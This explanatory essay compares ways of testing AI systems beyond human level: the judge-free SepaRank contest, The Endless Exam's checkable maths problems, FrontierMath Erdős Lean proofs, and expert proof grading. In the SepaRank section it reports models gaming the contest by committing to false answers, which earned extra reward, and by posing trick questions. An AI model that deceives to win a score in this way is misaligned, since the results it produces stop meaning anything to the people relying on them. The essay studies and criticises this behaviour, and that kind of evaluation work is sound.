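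In the simplest version, two models would take turns posing problems and earn points whenever the rival failed. But a model could score without being more intelligent, either by posing an unanswerable question such as "What number am I thinking of?" or by multiplying two enormous prime numbers and asking for the factors. Outside fields such as mathematics and programming, somebody also has to judge the answers, and a judge weaker than the players may not recognise a correct one.

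Han and colleagues' contest, SepaRank, has no judge. Each turn works as follows:

1. One model writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, which the others can't see.
2. Several other models each give the probability that the committed answer is yes.
3. The model that wrote the question earns more the further apart these probabilities are, as measured by their variance.
4. Each solver gets a penalty, the square of the distance between its probability and the committed answer (1 for yes, 0 for no).

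The penalty encourages solvers to report how confident they really are. A solver that thinks yes is 70% likely has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, if it reports 0.7. The expected penalty is 0.30 if it reports 1 and 0.25 if it reports 0.5.

This is also why a model should earn little by asking about secret information. If a model asks whether a number it has secretly chosen is even, every sensible solver reports 0.5. The probabilities don't differ, so the model that asked earns nothing. In one of the games, a model asked whether the thousandth decimal digit of pi is odd. GPT-5.4 nano replied that it didn't know the digit and gave a probability of about 0.5.

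The argument depends on solvers reporting low confidence when they can't determine the answer, and weak models often don't. GPT-4o mini gave confident answers, but 40% of them were on the wrong side of 0.5. Its average penalty was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 0.5. When solvers like that take part, even a question about a secret number can produce a spread. This should matter less among stronger models, for which the contest would be most useful.

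A model can also exaggerate small differences by packing many questions into one. Suppose one solver is 99% sure of each of 20 facts and another is 95% sure. Asked how likely it is that all 20 are true, the first should answer 82% and the second 36%. Han and colleagues think this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder. They worry more that models will write questions that only separate the weakest solvers from everyone else, and they propose choosing strong solvers more often as the game goes on.

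### What eleven models did with it

Han and colleagues ran ten games of twenty rounds with eleven models from five companies. In each round, every model wrote one question and five of the others answered it, for a total of 2,200 questions. They did this both with ordinary questions and with questions about what a short Python program would output. To save money, they set the models to reason as little as possible.

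GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 ranked highest on both kinds of question, and GPT-4o mini ranked last. A model's SepaRank score correlated at 0.94 with its average on standard benchmarks. With eleven models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.78 and 0.98. The correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.95 for WinoGrande to 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics. Han and colleagues warn that they ran few games and that the scores have wide margins of error.

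A correlation of 0.94 is impressive for a contest in which no person supplied any questions or answers. But some agreement was to be expected, since the models ranged in ability from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5. The result also can't show that the ranking would stay accurate once models had passed every benchmark written by people.

The questions were less impressive. Some were ordinary trivia, such as whether France shares a border with Brazil (it does, through French Guiana). One asked whether the solver's own name was on a list of five. Another asked whether exactly one of two statements was true: that 2 + 2 = 5, and that the question's author had committed to "no". The rules require the author to commit to an answer, but they don't require the question to have a true one.

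Han and colleagues found a serious flaw in this rule. By running the Python programs, they could tell that a model had committed to the wrong output 13% of the time, and these questions earned 2.4 times the reward of questions with correct answers. Suppose a program outputs 1 and its author commits to 0. A solver that works out the output reports 0.95, while one that suspects a trick reports 0.3. The author is rewarded for their disagreement, and the solver that calculated correctly gets a penalty of 0.90.

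GPT-5.5 scored highest and was the least honest, alternating between true and false answers to the same type of question. Claude Opus 4.8 committed to the correct output 97.5% of the time and put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs. It finished lower than its benchmark results suggested.

A test that is supposed to measure general ability shouldn't give a model a lower score just because its developer trained it to be honest, even if predicting a bluff takes intelligence, as it does in poker. In a separate experiment, where solvers could see who had written each question, some of them predicted bluffs well. One model kept asking whether the current year was 2025 and committing to yes, then asked about 2026 and committed to yes again. Kimi K2.7 noticed that the pattern didn't depend on the truth and predicted yes, which is clever but has nothing to do with the question.

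The organisers could cancel any question whose program gives a different output from the committed answer. But for ordinary questions, they would need a judge who knew the right answer, and the contest was designed to avoid needing one.

SepaRank also provides little information about distance. After each round, the organisers convert the scores to standard deviations above or below the average of the models taking part. A model's total is therefore a norm-referenced score, with other models as the norm group, and would fall if stronger models joined.

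### Networks, codes and an uncapped score

A test needs neither rivals nor judges if its problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) collects 69 such problems from 14 families. The goal in each is to find a mathematical object that is as large, or in some cases as small, as possible.

One family can be pictured as an airline map. Every airport has direct routes to at most four others, and a passenger can get from any airport to any other in at most five flights. The problem is to find the largest number of airports such a map can have. One flight from a given airport leads to at most 4 others. Each of these leads to at most 3 new ones, so there are at most 12 airports two flights away, and at most 36, 108 and 324 at three, four and five flights. Including the starting airport, the total is at most 485. The largest published map has 364 airports,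 and nobody knows the true maximum.

A computer can check a proposed map by counting the routes at each airport and finding the shortest journey between every pair. It doesn't need to know the best possible answer. The score is then

quality = number of airports / 364

Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra produced a valid map with 203 airports, for a quality of 0.56 (203 divided by the record of 364). A map with 400 airports would score 1.10, and an invalid map scores zero. For problems where smaller is better, Zhang inverts the fraction. He also measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much of the distance from the record to the proven limit a model has covered. By that measure, 400 airports would cover about a third of the distance from 364 to the limit of 485.

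The overall score is the average quality multiplied by 100. Zhang tested nine models, and gave three of them a second try with code, web access and two hours per problem:

| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Published records equalled with tools (of 30) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.9 | 143.2 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 180.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9 | 119.4 | 23 |

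No model beat any of the 30 published records. The scores above 100 come from the other 39 problems, for which Zhang used the results of his own search programs as the reference. Those results may be weaker than what mathematicians have published, so beating them doesn't show superhuman ability.

Matching a published record isn't strong evidence either when a model has web access, because it may be able to look the record up. Without tools, Astra averaged 0.76 on the same 30 problems. Failing to beat a record doesn't show that a model is worse than the best human, because a record is the best result found by everyone who has worked on a problem, sometimes over decades, and nobody has measured what one mathematician could do in two hours.

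Because the scores are uncapped, a single task can have a large effect on the average. The goal of one task is to find as many 64-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s as possible, such that any three strings have at least one position where all three digits differ. Astra gave a compact grid of 11 rows that generates 3^11, or 177,147, strings. That is nine times Zhang's reference, so this one problem adds 13 points to Astra's overall score. A valid grid with one more row would triple the number of strings and add another 26 points. On the airline map, beating the record could add less than 2 points, because the limit is 485. Opus 5.5 has the highest overall score mainly because of the string task and one about placing points to avoid small triangles, although Astra equalled more records.

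Each object has a natural unit, such as airports or strings, but Zhang's average across objects has none. Averaging the logarithms of the qualities would reduce the imbalance, but invalid answers would need separate treatment because their quality is zero.

The score also depends on the limit on how much a model can write. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 71.9 to 43.7 when Zhang set it to reason harder, because it reached that limit on 32 of the 69 problems.

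Once models solve the present versions of the exam, Zhang can extend it by asking for larger objects under the same rules. With at most three routes per airport and journeys of up to ten flights, Astra's maps averaged only 30% of the reference size. It may take a very long time to run out of such problems, but they all come from one narrow area of mathematics.

### Proofs that a computer can check

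Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof rather than an object. A computer can't check that a statement holds for all numbers by trying them one by one, but it can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, in which every step follows fixed rules.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to test models on 68 unproved conjectures. Most come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. A model succeeds if it proves or disproves a conjecture.

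Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 an attempt, GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts would cost about $10,000 per solution.

In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One was a problem Erdős posed in 1931. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. He conjectured that, for a set of n numbers, it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets in which it was about 22% of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. Two of its four attempts succeeded, at costs of $405 and $1,384.

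The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A count of solutions gives every problem equal weight, even though the problems differed widely in difficulty for the same model. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, once for $47, and two others in one attempt out of three. It never solved the remaining 63.

The number of solved problems has since risen quickly, to 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so the total is not any one model's score. Adamczewski and Bloom had complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures or costs, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate, so they fixed the problems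 and the budget in advance. But the published solutions may now enter the training data of later models, which would leave fewer problems for a fair comparison.

### What a correct proof leaves for people to judge

Solving an open problem doesn't prove ability beyond the human range, because a human might have been able to solve it too. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods. Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark for this reason. His selection of 68 favours problems that have attracted a lot of attention from mathematicians, which makes it a better test. It still depends on his judgement, and seven of the problems are about one type of set that he and Erdős both liked.

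Using an open problem as a test also requires knowing that it is still unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about.

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. Translating a proof into Lean can also be harder than producing it. When an OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean version had to prove a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite. A model that finds a good argument but can't formalise it within the budget scores zero.

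Experts can grade ordinary proofs instead, but the work takes many people. For the third round of First Proof (2026), thirty reviewers met for two days in October to grade five systems on ten research problems. The best system, ProofCouncil, which is built on Astra, solved nine. Astra by itself solved seven, for $36 in total. The reviewers also judged qualities that Lean does not check, and found that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. They could do this because every problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. A proof of several thousand pages in an unfamiliar style would be much harder to grade.

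### Skills that nobody can score

Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark tests the ability to solve problems but not the ability to find them, which many mathematicians consider harder. Neither a contest between opponents nor a program can measure how good a question is. Its value may become clear only after decades, when people see what it led to.

The same is true of much else that people call intelligent, such as comforting a friend, writing a novel or deciding whether a country should go to war. No rules settle who did better at these. SepaRank allows questions about them, but it would score only how well a model predicted the committed answer. People are often good at comparing two novels, but it is hard to see how they could recognise advice far wiser than any they could have given.

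A model far ahead of people in checkable tasks may not be far ahead in the rest, although a positive manifold would suggest that it should be. Developers can train a model on millions of tasks that a computer marks automatically, but not on tasks that nobody can mark. The model may therefore be much better at games, code and formal proofs than at judgement. Stockfish is the extreme case, rated almost 1,000 points above Carlsen but unable to discuss the game.
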